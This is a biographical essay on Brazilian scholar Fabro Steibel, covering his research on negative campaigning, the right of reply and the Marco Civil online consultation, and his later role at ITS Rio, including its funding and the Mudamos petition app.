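# Fabro Steibel: from communication research to executive director of ITS Rio

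## Training in communication, early research on election campaigns, and teaching

Fabro Steibel is a Brazilian communication scholar who runs a digital policy institute, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), as its executive director. He started out in advertising, which he was teaching at Estácio de Sá University in 2005 while finishing a master's degree in communication at the Fluminense Federal University (UFF), where he studied how presidential candidates attack one another on television. He then went on to a doctorate at the University of Leeds, in England, and spent part of 2010 as a visiting researcher at the University of California San Diego. He later returned to UFF for postdoctoral research on online public consultations, internet forums in which a government invites comments on a policy or draft law, before becoming director of ITS Rio. He has also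 held appointments with the Open Government Partnership (OGP), an international body that assesses its member governments' reform commitments, and on the council that advises Brazil's data protection authority.

### Free airtime and the right of reply

Brazilian candidates campaign on radio and television in slots that the state allocates and pays for, as Kira, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Current Challenges in Digital Elections*. The system is known as HGPE, the Portuguese initials for "free electoral advertising time", and includes both block programmes and short spots. A candidate's share of the time depends on the office sought, the party and the coalition.

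Electoral courts can change that share. A candidate who is attacked may ask for a right of reply. If the court grants it, the candidate gets airtime to answer, and the offending campaign may lose some of its own. In *Campanha negativa*, Steibel (2005) traced this right to the Electoral Code of 1965 and a 1966 amendment against propaganda meant to slander, defame or insult. Parties used the right more and more from 1989, and Congress passed new rules for it in 1997.

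Two rulings by the Superior Electoral Court during the 2002 elections show when a candidate could win airtime to reply. On 1 October, days before the first round, the court dismissed an appeal in a case that one presidential candidate, José Serra, had brought against another, Ciro Gomes. It held that insinuating that a candidate has grown rich illicitly is an insult and justifies a reply (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, *Direito de Resposta*, 2008). A week earlier, it had held that a reply is also due when a message distorts data to make voters believe something untrue, a test that the regional electoral court of Sergipe (TRE-SE) includes in its digest of case law.

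### The 2005 article

Steibel's starting point in 2005 was that Brazilian academics had hardly studied negative campaigning as a subject in its own right, even though the country's judges, politicians and journalists dealt with it at every election. Academics had treated it as one persuasive technique among several, or as a symptom of declining political ethics, usually without defining it.

The foreign literature was much larger, and Steibel drew on Richard Lau and Lee Sigelman's review of 55 works. They had tested four common beliefs: that voters remember attacks better than positive messages, that attacks work, that voters dislike them, and that they harm democracy. The studies did not agree on any of the four. On turnout, for instance, Stephen Ansolabehere and Shanto Iyengar had concluded from experiments in screening rooms that attacks drive non-partisan voters away from politics. Steven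 Finkel and John Geer then compared American turnout from 1960 to 1992 with the tone of presidential campaign ads and suggested the opposite. Steibel thought part of the problem was that researchers used the same words for different things, which made comparisons between countries especially unreliable.

He therefore proposed a set of terms. "Negative campaigning" is the umbrella: all the messages in a campaign that aim to attach unfavourable ideas to an opponent. Positive campaigning has the same electoral purposes (to shrink the other side's support, win over the undecided and widen one's own margin) but talks about the sponsor instead. Under the umbrella come three styles, which apply to single messages:

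- Criticism places the opponent in a bad light on some theme of policy.
- Comparison takes a theme common to both candidates and brings out the differences between them.
- Attack starts from personal points and tries to devalue the opponent's image.

A researcher classifies a message by its form first, then by its content. A message that presents information about both the sponsor and the opponent is comparison. If the sponsor is absent, the message is criticism or attack, depending on what it is essentially about. Three invented messages from a race for mayor illustrate the categories. "Waiting times at the clinics doubled under Mayor Prado" is criticism, because it concerns health policy and mentions only the opponent. "Mayor Prado closed two clinics; I will open four" is comparison. "Mayor Prado is a coward who has never kept a promise" is attack.

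Real messages are harder to sort, as Steibel's own example from a São Paulo contest between Marta Suplicy and José Serra shows. He classed a complaint that Suplicy had made education worse as criticism, and the same complaint followed by Serra's plan for teacher training as comparison. A third message asked why Suplicy, having failed to do the job in four years, should need four more. Steibel classed it as an attack because it cast doubt on her personal capacity as an administrator, but another coder could reasonably call it criticism of her record in office. He allowed that the styles may overlap in practice, but gave no rule for messages that judge a politician's competence, which are common in campaign material.

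In the article, Steibel also compares two traditions on what makes a campaign bad for democracy. In the "paradigm of truth", a campaign is judged by the accuracy of its information. The classic reference is Walter Lippmann, who argued that citizens know politics only through pictures in their heads and need independent organisations to supply reliable facts. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, also in this tradition, treated attack advertising as deceptive in *Dirty Politics* and wanted it eliminated. In later work with two colleagues, she made an exception for comparison, which she thought campaigns should encourage. Steibel's typology keeps her distinction between attack and comparison and adds criticism.

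The "paradigm of argument", which Steibel took mainly from the Brazilian scholar Wilson Gomes, assumes that political speech is and always will be persuasion. Campaigns are therefore judged by whether the competitors argue under clear rules that benefit them all. People who judge modern campaigns by truth worry that facts are disappearing, while those who judge them by argument worry that the contest has lost its moral rules. The first approach overlooks the rhetoric that goes into producing self-evident facts, and the second requires only that candidates intend to be truthful, without examining the quality of their data.

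Whether campaign spots are judged by truth or by argument matters for the right of reply. A misleading spot that gets a prompt answer fails the standard of truth but comes close to meeting the standard of argument. Steibel described the right of reply mostly in terms of argument, as a way to keep a minimum equality of participation among candidates and punish those who break the rules. The court's 2002 test about distorted data applies the standard of truth.

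Steibel also argued that as electoral judges get better at recognising offences, campaign consultants get better at wording attacks that judges cannot punish. He proposed a precise definition of negative campaigning that went beyond the legal categories of slander, defamation and insult. However, he did not specify which of his three styles should entitle the target to a reply. This makes the proposal hard to apply, because a court that granted airtime for every criticism would be policing ordinary political argument. He acknowledged that other countries do without this remedy. The United States protects political messages from any censorship, and he described a British model in which a standing commission issues opinions with no legal force.

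Borba (2015), a Brazilian advocate of less control, later objected in *Propaganda negativa nas eleições presidenciais brasileiras* that rules meant to keep the contest fair treat voters as unable to judge for themselves. The rules also reduce what voters get to hear, since some facts about a candidate will only come from an opponent. This argument doesn't fit neatly into either of Steibel's paradigms, because it allows a harsh tone as long as the content is useful.

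### The 2006 dissertation and later research

Steibel wrote the master's dissertation under Afonso de Albuquerque, a specialist in televised election advertising, and defended it on 4 August 2006. *Propaganda negativa e judicialização da política no horário eleitoral presidencial de 2002* (Steibel, 2006) treats the typology as part of a larger question about the "judicialisation of politics", the movement of political disputes into the courts. Steibel argued that the right of reply was a form of judicialisation that nobody had yet studied in Brazil, and raised doubts about applying such a remedy to political speech.

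The evidence came from the 2002 presidential election and consisted of the requests for a right of reply that parties filed with the Superior Electoral Court and the negative campaigns that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Serra, Gomes and Anthony Garotinho ran on television. Comparing the two could in principle show which negative messages ended up before a judge. The abstract describes this design but reports no results, so it does not answer Steibel's 2005 question of whether Lula's Workers' Party had used negative campaigning as a strategy in 2002.

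In the article, Steibel cited work by Alessandra Aldé and Juliano Borges, who found that the official websites of Serra and Gomes hosted a mutual smear campaign unmatched in the free broadcasts. A study of broadcasts and court requests would miss most of that exchange. Aldé and Marialva Carlos Barbosa were among the dissertation's examiners. In 2007 Steibel published *Feios, sujos e malvados* ("Ugly, dirty and bad"), a book about politicians, judges and the 2002 campaign on television. Borba lists it among his references.

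The right of reply was still little studied eight years after the dissertation, when Piva (2014), in *Campanhas eleitorais e democracia*, presented it as a topic to bring into the social sciences. Piva examined the 40 requests filed in the presidential races from 2002 to 2010 and was more hopeful about the remedy than Steibel had been. Piva hypothesized that a granted reply pushes both candidates to talk about the same theme, which gives voters better information. Like Steibel, Piva was concerned about definitions, noting that judges have wide discretion in deciding what counts as offensive.

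In *Electoral Campaign Attacks*, the economists Nakaguma and Souza (2022) later used right-of-reply lawsuits to track who attacks whom. They compared candidates who had virtually tied for second and third place, and found that candidates with an electoral advantage are more likely to be attacked. If Steibel was right that consultants learn to stay just inside the law, lawsuits will undercount the more skilful attacks.

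Quadros and Silva (2022) applied Steibel's typology to social media in *A campanha negativa dos presidenciáveis do Facebook em 2018*. They collected 1,840 Facebook posts by the five main presidential candidates of 2018, all but 162 of them from the first round. They sorted the posts into eleven categories using another researcher's scheme, then classified the negative ones by Steibel's three styles. Negative campaigning was scarce in the first round, which they attributed to the large number of candidates, since an attack on one rival may simply benefit another. It was more common in the second round, when it dealt mostly with personal matters and less with politics.

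That agrees with Borba's study of 123 hours of free television broadcasts from 1989 to 2014, which found that negative advertising was rare on average and concentrated in second rounds. The share of personal attacks is less certain. Quadros and Silva quote Steibel's definitions almost word for word, but then describe attacks as insults and scandals about candidates' private lives, and criticism and comparison as more rational styles. Steibel's example of an attack was a question about a mayor's four years in office. A coder who followed the narrower description would find fewer attacks than one who followed the example, so counts from different studies are not comparable unless their coders agree on what counts as an attack.

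### Leeds, San Diego and the teaching posts

The evidence for the years after 2006 is mostly biographical notes, which authors and speakers usually supply themselves. The Open Government Partnership's undated profile, *Fabro Steibel*, lists a PhD in Media from the University of Leeds. The author note in a chapter on online consultations, *Consultas públicas online e o marco digital no processo legislativo brasileiro* (Steibel, 2012), mentions a doctorate in England in "communication and politics". Neither gives the thesis title, supervisor or year of award. Steibel must have received the degree between the master's defence in August 2006 and the 2012 chapter.

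The same chapter may give some indication of its argument. Steibel refers there to his 2011 study on how to judge regulatory institutions, in which he argued that nobody can assess a regulator's performance without first working out what question the institution was created to answer. His example is again negative campaigning. Every available way of regulating it looks inadequate until one knows what courts or journalists can do about it, and it makes sense to ask whether the institution is accountable only after that.

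This extends the 2005 contrast. An electoral court set up to keep the contest even should not be marked down for leaving voters misinformed, nor a fact-checking body for failing to share out airtime. The approach is limited because an institution can answer its founding question very well even when the question is a poor one. Steibel would presumably reply that the choice of question is itself open to political argument, since in the chapter he sides with policy scholars who deny that any technical solution is free of values.

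Steibel's 2011 study may be his doctoral thesis, but this is a guess based on its subject, its date and his background. The chapter's bibliography has no entry for the study, and the text doesn't identify it as the thesis.

The evidence for Steibel's stay in San Diego is similar. The 2012 author note lists him as a visiting researcher there in 2010, without giving a department, host or project. A 2024 speaker's note, the e-Governance Conference's *Fabro Steibel*, also lists the university among his past institutions.

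Steibel's teaching moved from advertising to technology as his interests changed. In 2005 he taught on the advertising degree at Estácio de Sá and supervised students' final papers, according to the author note in his article from that year. His Open Government Partnership profile lists him as Professor of New Technologies and Innovation at the Rio campus of ESPM, a Brazilian school of advertising and marketing. The profile gives no dates for the post but lists it alongside his directorship of ITS Rio, so he held both at the same time.

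In 2012 Steibel was a *publicitário*, an advertising professional, but the organisers of the 2024 conference introduced him as a "lawyer". None of the four notes, including the one from 2024, mentions a law degree, and the degrees they do name are in communication and media. Steibel may have taken a law degree after 2012, or the organisers may have made a mistake, perhaps because he has written on electoral courts and sits on a data protection council.

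## Research on online public consultation and the Marco Civil

In 2012 Steibel published a chapter on online consultations, in which governments ask citizens for advice. According to its author note, he was then doing postdoctoral research in UFF's graduate programme in communication. The note also lists work on the design of consultation websites, in partnership with the Brazilian government and international think tanks, including the site for the Marco Civil da Internet. This 2014 Brazilian law on rights and duties in internet use began as an online consultation in 2009 and 2010. The note doesn't make clear whether Steibel helped build the site or only studied it. In the chapter he writes as a researcher who had interviewed the site's managers.

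Steibel's new subject was close to his old one, because an electoral court that grants airtime and a website that takes comments on a bill both set rules for how people may speak and answer one another. He still judged institutions by their founding question, as in his 2011 study of regulators, and he again drew on Wilson Gomes, the source of his "paradigm of argument".

In 2012 Steibel presented the Marco Civil case to Brazilian communication scholars. That year he also presented it in English at ICEGOV, a conference on electronic government, in the paper *Designing online deliberation using web 2.0 technologies*. He and Federico Beltramelli compared the Marco Civil consultation with one on digital television in Uruguay.

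Steibel's visiting post at the United Nations University in Macau is poorly documented, and its dates are uncertain. The host was probably the university's electronic government unit, since that was his field. According to UNU-EGOV (2021), the unit was based in Macau for ten years before it moved to Guimarães, Portugal, on 1 July 2014, so if it hosted Steibel, his visit took place before then.

### The consultation of 2009 and 2010

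The Marco Civil began as an alternative to a criminal bill. *Notes on the creation and impacts of Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (Souza, Steibel and Lemos, 2017) reports that the version of the bill associated with Senator Eduardo Azeredo threatened up to four years in prison for unlocking a mobile phone or copying songs from a CD to another device. A petition against the bill gathered 150,000 signatures. Ronaldo Lemos had proposed a civil framework instead in a newspaper article in May 2007, and President Lula publicly backed civil rules in 2009.

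Steibel dates the start of the project to September 2009, when officials at the Ministry of Justice invited specialists from the Center for Technology and Society (CTS) to design the website. CTS was a research centre at the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio de Janeiro. The Ministry of Culture provided the blogging platform.

Brazilian agencies had put consultations online before the Marco Civil. Between 1998 and 2003 the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, published on its website the comments it had received by letter or email. Steibel considered the Marco Civil consultation new because the debate itself took place on the site, where participants could read and answer one another.

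The first round ran from 29 October to 17 December 2009 and covered general principles such as privacy, freedom of expression and net neutrality (the rule that networks treat all data alike). Officials and outside experts then read the comments and wrote a draft bill, which the public could discuss article by article from 8 April to 30 May 2010. Much of the organising team had thought 30 days would be enough. Souza and colleagues recall that the longest and most formal submissions arrived just before the deadline, and that the organisers extended the second round by a week.

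The two rounds drew more than 2,000 contributions, which were not binding on the ministry. Steibel called the consultation collaborative but stressed that its managers were testing principles the ministry had already set, and that they kept final responsibility for the text.

The ministry's handling of two articles of the draft bill shows how it used this power. The first originally made an internet service liable for a user's post if it ignored a complaint from the person offended. *A segunda fase da consulta do marco civil da internet* (Bragatto, Sampaio and Nicolás, 2015) analysed a sample of comments, 85 of which opposed the government's position on this article. Critics argued that only a judge should decide which posts must be removed. While the consultation was still open, the ministry rewrote the article so that a service would be liable only if it disobeyed a court order. Another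 47 comments objected to the second article, which made internet providers store connection records for up to six months. The ministry kept this requirement, and the bill sent to Congress lengthened the period to a year.

So opposition on the website was not enough by itself. The liability rule had also come under attack in the major newspapers, and it is hard to tell how much the comments contributed to the ministry's change of mind.

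### Choosing the democratic result first

Steibel mainly argues in the chapter that technology does not determine the democratic result of a consultation, meaning the kind of exchange it creates between citizens and government, so designers must choose the result they want before they build the website. He starts from John Street's view that a technology is more than a device because it includes decisions about how the device should work. A comment box, for instance, can collect isolated opinions or host a conversation, depending on whether users can see and answer each other. Which version is better depends on the purpose of the box. Steibel also supports his argument with Herbert Simon's account of design as the planning of artefacts to meet prior goals.

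Officials who never discuss a consultation's purpose will still build a site that favours one kind of participation over another, if only by accident. Something like this happened in the Marco Civil consultation. The site let users vote comments up or down, but early comments collected more votes, so the organisers decided they could not use the votes to compare comments.

To show that purposes can conflict, Steibel used three standards that the communication scholar Deen Freelon had proposed in 2010 for judging political forums online:

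- On the liberal standard, a forum should let individuals inform themselves and express their views, and should protect them from outside pressure.
- On the communitarian standard, it should strengthen ties within groups and help new groups to form.
- On the deliberative standard, it should get people to discuss common problems as equals, give public reasons and respond to better arguments.

He then named three possible designs: a personal page for each user, forums where groups can gather, and forms for commenting on a shared document. Suppose a ministry is consulting on how long internet providers should keep connection records. With personal pages, a network engineer can set out her whole case in her own way, which is a success by the liberal standard. But nobody has to read it or reply, so the site may produce no community or deliberation.

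Group forums would help privacy activists find one another and agree on a position, as the communitarian standard requires. But a member with doubts might keep quiet, which would fail the liberal standard. If police investigators had their own forum, the two sides would never have to answer each other, so the deliberative standard wouldn't be met either.

A form attached to the draft article keeps activists and investigators on the same question and gives them equal space. It fits the deliberative standard best, as long as they can read and answer each other's comments. It does little to build group ties, and people who think the ministry is asking the wrong question have no obvious place to say so.

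Steibel returned to the comparison in a later chapter, *Designing Web 2.0 Tools for Online Public Consultation*, which covers the Marco Civil and the Gabinete Digital ("digital cabinet"), a site run by the state government of Rio Grande do Sul. In the Gabinete's consultation on road traffic, citizens sent in 2,100 suggestions, which officials merged into 600 proposals. Visitors then saw two random proposals at a time and picked the one they preferred. About 100,000 registered users cast more than 240,000 votes, and the government gave priority to the ten most popular proposals.

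Users of the Gabinete could not discuss anything with one another. The Marco Civil site gave users profile pages and let them reply, so it could meet parts of all three of Freelon's standards. The Gabinete could meet parts of the deliberative standard, less of the communitarian one and none of the liberal one. It attracted far more people than the Marco Civil site, but Freelon's standards don't measure the number of participants. The comparison is based on the tools each site offered, not on what people wrote there, which the chapter leaves to future research.

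A harder problem is who chooses the purpose of a consultation. A ministry that opts for comment forms on a draft bill has already decided that the public will discuss the wording and not whether the country needs the law. Steibel recognised this danger and cited a study of the public hearings on the Belo Monte dam, where the organisers had strategically controlled the exchange of arguments. He also agreed with Stephen Coleman, a scholar of digital democracy, that people should debate what is wrong with democratic government before anyone offers technology as the solution. But he did not explain how this debate would happen, or what citizens could do if officials skipped it.

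### What a consultation needs

Steibel thought that four things had to be in place before a consultation of this kind could start:

- an engaged online public with an interest in the subject
- a government that really wants to share power over legislation
- a technical interface through which citizens and government can interact
- the expertise to turn online comments into legislative text

Steibel drew the four conditions from the Marco Civil. Activists in the MegaNão ("Mega No") movement had already mobilised online, CTS had proposed a legal alternative to the Azeredo bill, Lula's government saw the internet as a social good, and the project's managers liked the idea of making policy collaboratively. Steibel regarded the conditions as necessary but said it was too early to tell whether they were sufficient. It is difficult to show that they are even necessary from one success, because that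 would require looking for consultations that went ahead without one of them.

Steibel's conditions also concern only the start of a consultation, and don't cover what the government owes participants once they have commented. Brazil held an online consultation on copyright reform too, but the resulting bill never reached Congress, as Valente, Kira and Ruiz (2017) point out in *Marco Civil vs. Copyright Reform*. They found that both draft bills ran into problems with infrastructure, creating a good environment for discussion, and responsiveness.

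### Whether consultation changes lawmaking

In 2012 Steibel argued that online consultations had changed the "software" of politics but not yet its "hardware". He borrowed the metaphor from Gomes, who held that new technologies quickly change how citizens and government communicate (the software) but are much slower to affect political institutions (the hardware). Steibel described these institutions, including the legislative process, as still closed, specialised and resistant to change. Two years after the consultation ended, the Marco Civil bill had stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress.

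The Chamber had meanwhile opened its own consultation on the bill, with a digital library, a discussion forum and a timeline of the bill's progress. Steibel was not impressed by the better tools, and asked how anyone could explain to citizens who had already taken part that they should debate practically the same subject again.

Congress eventually passed the bill, and President Dilma Rousseff signed it on 23 April 2014. The final vote had been postponed more than 20 times, according to ITS Rio's *Brazil's Internet Bill of Rights* (2018). Although the bill passed, its history mostly supports Steibel's pessimism. The text spent more than a year inside the government before it reached Congress in August 2011, partly because new ministers wanted a different approach. It then made little progress until 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence had been spying on Brazil. Rousseff's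 government made the Marco Civil part of its response and asked Congress to treat it as urgent, although little in the bill concerned espionage.

Souza and colleagues, Steibel among them, called the Snowden revelations crucial. They also saw the earlier delay as a sign that popular participation was fragile, because after a long public consultation the decision to send the text to Congress was again up to ministers. This was a concession, since some of them had helped create the consultation and they praise its openness elsewhere in the article.

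Negotiators also changed the text after the public consultation ended. They excluded copyright infringement from the new liability rule and won over part of the private sector with a clause protecting new business models. They added data protection provisions from another draft bill, including an express consent requirement, but omitted the exceptions that accompanied it.

Even so, Bragatto and colleagues point out that the law was based on the text that came out of the consultation. They think the consultation also helped the bill through Congress, because the groups that campaigned for it could say that citizens had written it together.

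Participation was concentrated among a few users. Bragatto and colleagues analysed 363 of the 1,141 comments from the second round, covering the articles on general principles, connection records and liability for users' posts. They chose these articles because they had attracted the most comments, so the results do not represent the whole round. The sample came from 83 users, 15 of whom wrote 63% of the on-topic messages. Similarly, 14 users had sent 455 of the 686 comments in the first round. The researchers suspected that only a specialised public had taken part, and attributed this mainly to poor publicity.

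The discussion was good. Nearly half of the messages in the sample responded to other participants, 64% cited a source of information, and fewer than ten were rude, even though nobody was actively moderating. These results fill part of the gap in the comparison with the Gabinete Digital by showing that people used the Marco Civil site for the kind of debate its tools allowed.

Bragatto and colleagues also found that the bill sent to Congress wholly or partly reflected 49.3% of the comments, and concluded that participants had real influence. The figure probably overstates that influence, because a third of the messages already supported the government's position, and a comment can match the final text without having changed anything. The rewritten liability article is better evidence of influence, because there the government moved towards its critics.

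Capone, Ituassu and colleagues (2022), in *O Marco Civil da Internet*, looked for influence in news coverage and in Congress. They compiled a list of 322 distinct arguments from 2,095 comments on the site and 4,177 tweets. Three coders then searched for these arguments in 575 news items and in 175 speeches in Congress, all but eight of them from the Chamber.

| Where the coders looked | Arguments found, out of 322 | Share |
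|---|---|---|
| Press | 229 | 71% |
| Chamber of Deputies | 97 | 30% |
| Senate | 26 | 8% |

The Senate's figure is low partly because senators gave very few speeches. Seven of them used at least one argument from the list, compared with 93 of 167 in the Chamber. The politicians' priorities also differed from those of the participants, who had discussed the removal of online content at length. Deputies said little about it, and senators did not mention it.

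Capone and colleagues do not claim that the consultation caused the later debate, and their design could not show that it did. A journalist or deputy could have learned many of the arguments from other sources, for example that all data traffic should receive equal treatment. One of the ten most widespread arguments, that the United States tracks other people's communications, was prominent in 2013 largely because of Snowden. The researchers searched for press coverage from January 2009 onward and found none from before the consultation, but they searched for the name "Marco Civil", which few people used before then. A better test would compare the debate with the debate on a similar bill that had no consultation.

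None of this settles Steibel's point about institutions, which depends on whether governments kept consulting people in this way. For a time they did. In early 2015 the Brazilian government opened online consultations on the rules for implementing the Marco Civil and on a data protection law, as the Internet Society's *Building Trust* (2015) reported. Two years later, in *A tale of two consultations*, Kira, Ruiz and Valente (2017) described a decline in participation initiatives. They blamed the worsening political and economic situation and the failure to make direct participation a firm part of Brazil's institutions. Limited internet access was a further obstacle, since only about half of homes had a connection.

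The Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, dates that paper 3 July 2025 on its web page, but the citation on the same page gives IT for Change as the publisher and 2017 as the year. The same three researchers, then at InternetLab in São Paulo, also wrote the overview of Brazil in IT for Change's series *Voice or Chatter?* (2017), and that overview may be the same paper under another title. The paper therefore describes a decline in the mid-2010s and doesn't cover Brazil in 2025.

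Barros (2016), in *Os desafios das consultas públicas online*, studied the three platforms that hosted consultations on the Marco Civil and recommended that the law provide for consultations as a regular part of decision-making. Brazil already had a 1999 law on public consultation, but it only allowed officials to consult the public on matters of general interest. In 2012, Steibel had noted that no single agency coordinated the use of technology across the Brazilian government, and he thought the public therefore saw online consultations as random events.

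## Joining ITS Rio and becoming its executive director

ITS Rio was founded in 2013, the year before the Marco Civil became law. Ronaldo Lemos, Carlos Affonso Souza and Sérgio Branco each sign as "founder and director" in its *Relatório Anual 2016* (2017). Souza writes there that nobody is the author of the Marco Civil, but that the founders belong to the group that conceived it. Steibel, who had studied the Marco Civil consultation as a researcher, was not a founder. He joined the institute between 2013 and about the start of 2016.

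### The founders and the Center for Technology and Society

The institute is connected through its founders to CTS, the research centre that helped design the Marco Civil consultation. Lemos founded CTS at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school, according to his RightsCon speaker profile, *Ronaldo Lemos*. He directed it from 2003 to 2013, if WordDisk's *Ronaldo Lemos*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, is right. Branco taught civil law and intellectual property at the same law school from 2006 to 2013, according to the University of Geneva's *Sérgio Branco*. So two of the three founders seem to have left their posts there in 2013, the year ITS Rio opened.

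In the annual report, Lemos says the institute builds on more than ten years of the founders' work, but he doesn't mention CTS. Souza comes closest to mentioning it, joking that the founders keep meeting at the beach, first in Copacabana, then Botafogo, then Flamengo. The Getulio Vargas Foundation has its headquarters on Botafogo beach, and ITS Rio's office was on Flamengo beach at the time.

ITS Rio can fairly claim to continue its founders' work at CTS, but it did not carry out the 2009–2010 consultation. Branco (2023) did not make this distinction in *Carta de Manifestação de Interesse* when he wrote that ITS Rio had taken an active part in every stage of the legislative process behind the Marco Civil. The bill reached Congress in August 2011, before the institute existed.

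### Legal form and funding

ITS Rio is a non-profit association with 501(c)(3) status, the American tax status for charities, which makes it easier for foundations in the United States to give it money. Under *ITS's Guidelines and Independence* (2017), no funder may provide more than 20% of the institute's total budget, supporters may not interfere in projects or results, and an outside firm audits the accounts every year. A growing share of the income comes from the institute's own courses.

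The public information is not detailed enough to check the 20% limit. The annual report puts "funders and partners" in a single list, without amounts. The list includes Google Brasil, Facebook, the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations, the World Bank and the British Embassy, some of which may have given no money.

Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS)* lists two grants from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, of $575,000 in 2017 and $900,000 in 2019. It doesn't give the period each grant covered. If ITS Rio had received the whole second grant in one year, it would have needed a budget of at least $4.5 million to stay within its limit. If the grant had been spread evenly over three years, it would have needed at least $1.5 million a year.

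The limit also applies to each funder separately, so several technology companies could together supply much more than a fifth of the budget. This matters because ITS Rio works on the rules that govern such companies. From 2014, for example, it contributed a case study to an international comparison of when internet services should be liable for what their users post.

### The executive director's job

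Under the 2017 guidelines, an unpaid board makes the institute's fundamental decisions, including choosing its lines of work and appointing its officers. Steibel therefore answers to a board, and he works alongside three founders who have kept senior titles.

Branco has the formal authority to act for the institute. His 2023 letter registering ITS Rio to vote in the election for Brazil's Internet Steering Committee gives his title as *diretor presidente* (roughly, "president") and describes him as the institute's legal representative. Lemos is chief scientific officer, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ronaldo Lemos*. Souza spoke for the institute as "Co-founder and Director" in *ITS Rio joins GNI*, the announcement that it had joined the Global Network Initiative, an international group concerned with free expression and privacy.

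Steibel probably runs ITS Rio from day to day, as executive directors usually do. The founders' other commitments make this more likely. Lemos's profile, for example, also mentions a law firm partnership, a visiting professorship at Columbia, a weekly newspaper column and a television programme. But Steibel has had many outside appointments too, and we can't tell from their titles who chooses the projects or gives publications final approval.

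### When Steibel arrived and when he became director

The Org, a website of organisation charts, lists Steibel as executive director since October 2013, which would mean the institute appointed him in its first year. He more likely joined in October 2013 and the site applied his current title to the whole period, but nothing from ITS Rio confirms the date.

The annual report's staff list is the earliest firm evidence that Steibel worked at ITS Rio. It must date from about the start of 2016, because the report describes that year as the year ahead. The list gives no job titles, even for the founders, so it doesn't show whether he was already executive director. The founders and a board member signed the report's essays, but Steibel didn't sign any.

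There is also weak evidence that he had arrived earlier. The report lists a SIRCA event in Cape Town among those that ITS Rio's staff attended in 2014 and 2015. SIRCA is a research programme run from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, which The Org lists among Steibel's previous employers. He would have been an obvious person to send, but the report doesn't name who attended.

Steibel had become executive director by February 2018, when someone last updated his profile on the website of CopyrightX, a Harvard copyright course that ITS Rio has taught in Brazil with the State University of Rio de Janeiro since 2014. The profile's heading gives his title as "Chief Project Officer", but the text below it gives it as executive director. The simplest explanation is that he was chief project officer first and that whoever updated the text forgot to change the heading. If so, he was promoted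 between late 2013 and February 2018, probably towards the end of that period. He was still executive director in 2024, when the e-Governance Conference introduced him as a speaker.

### Mudamos: from debate to signatures

Mudamos ("We change") is the ITS Rio project closest to Steibel's earlier research. The institute launched it in partnership with Google in 2015 as a website for debating public policy. Anyone could register and comment. Debates ran in cycles, each on one theme. A specialist organisation worked with ITS Rio to analyse the comments and turn them into recommendations for the responsible public officials. An ombudsperson and a transparency committee with members from government, universities and civil society oversaw the process.

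In its first year the Mudamos site covered two themes, political reform and public security, and attracted about 2,500 registrations. The Gabinete Digital had attracted about 40 times as many users. Steibel had thought a consultation needed a government willing to share power over legislation, which Mudamos lacked. ITS Rio's *Mudamos* explains that officials received the resulting policies and that the project's network had to follow up on them. The officials had no obligation to act on the policies.

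The second version of Mudamos was an app that let voters sign citizen-proposed bills by phone. Brazil's constitution allows citizens to propose a bill if enough voters sign it, and campaigners usually collected the signatures on paper. In 2016 ITS Rio was one of five winners of a Google competition for non-profit organisations, as ABES's *Google divulga os vencedores do Desafio de Impacto Social 2016* reported. It used the prize money to build the app, which it launched in April 2017.

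The app records the lists of signatures in a blockchain, a shared ledger in which nobody can change earlier entries without others noticing. ITS Rio's page about the app, *Mudamos*, says the lists are registered daily and that not even the institute can alter a registered list. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mudamos signature collection app* says they are registered weekly and that the code is public, so anyone can verify the signatures.

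Suppose residents of a small town need 300 signatures for a bill on bus timetables. Once the app has registered their list, an official who opposes the bill can't delete 50 names unnoticed, because the list would no longer match the ledger. The ledger doesn't keep out false names, though. That depends on how well the app checks that each signer is a real voter and signs only once. The ledger also doesn't protect signatures until they are registered, so weekly registration leaves them unprotected for longer than daily registration.

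The two accounts also differ on how many signatures a federal bill needs. ITS Rio puts the number at 1.5 million, and the directory puts it at around 1.7 million. The constitution sets the threshold at 1% of the electorate, which was a little under 150 million when the app came out, so ITS Rio's figure is closer. State bills can need about 60,000 signatures, and bills in most municipalities need 300, according to ITS Rio.

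These thresholds help explain why ITS Rio expected the app to matter most in local politics. LATINNO's *Mudamos App*, an entry in a database of democratic innovations in Latin America, records more than 100,000 downloads. If 100,000 people had signed the same federal bill, they would have provided only about 7% of the signatures it needed, though that number would be more than enough for a state bill. The entry also records a partnership in João Pessoa, the capital of the state of Paraíba. It calls the partner the municipality, but the initials it gives, CMJP, are those of the city council, which would receive any local bill.

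Downloads are a poor measure of success, since people can install an app and never sign anything. The app makes it easier for citizens to put a proposal before a legislature, which is a real gain over handing recommendations to officials, but legislators can still reject or ignore a bill that has enough signatures.

The change from website to app also moved Mudamos away from discussion, because a signature shows support for a text that somebody else has written. By the deliberative standard Steibel had used in his research, the original website was the better design, since it asked people to comment on a common problem. The app is suited to showing that a proposal has enough support for legislators to consider it.

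It is unclear how much of Mudamos was Steibel's own work. A chief project officer would normally have had some responsibility for it, but ITS Rio presents it as the institute's project. His part in the wider discussion about such tools is better documented. In 2019 he spoke as executive director at TICTeC, a conference on the effects of civic technology (digital tools for taking part in public life). His panel used Latin American examples to discuss how such projects have an impact. The programme gives the topic but not what he said.

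### Other work at the institute

Two projects from 2015 involved bodies that Steibel had already come across in his research. One was for the government of Rio Grande do Sul, which ran the Gabinete Digital. The state was building Login Cidadão ("citizen login"), a single account for public services and online participation. ITS Rio worked with the World Bank and an American consultancy, Robinson + Yu, to write its terms of use and privacy policy. A single account saves citizens from registering repeatedly, but it can also link separate databases and give officials easier access to personal data. The institute had to foresee how that might violate users' privacy and write rules to prevent it.

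The other project was a dispute with Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. In June 2015 Anatel was considering whether to block mobile phones that it had not certified. ITS Rio and Access Now, an international digital rights group, submitted a study calling this disproportionate. The system would find the phones by checking each handset's unique identification number, and the two groups warned that the resulting database could be used for mass surveillance. They also argued that blocking would cut off poorer Brazilians who had no other way to get online. The result was modest, as Anatel did not give up the plan but replied that it was still examining the matter and would inform users before taking any measure.

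The annual report doesn't name the staff who worked on either project. Steibel's previous research makes it plausible that he contributed, but doesn't show that he did.

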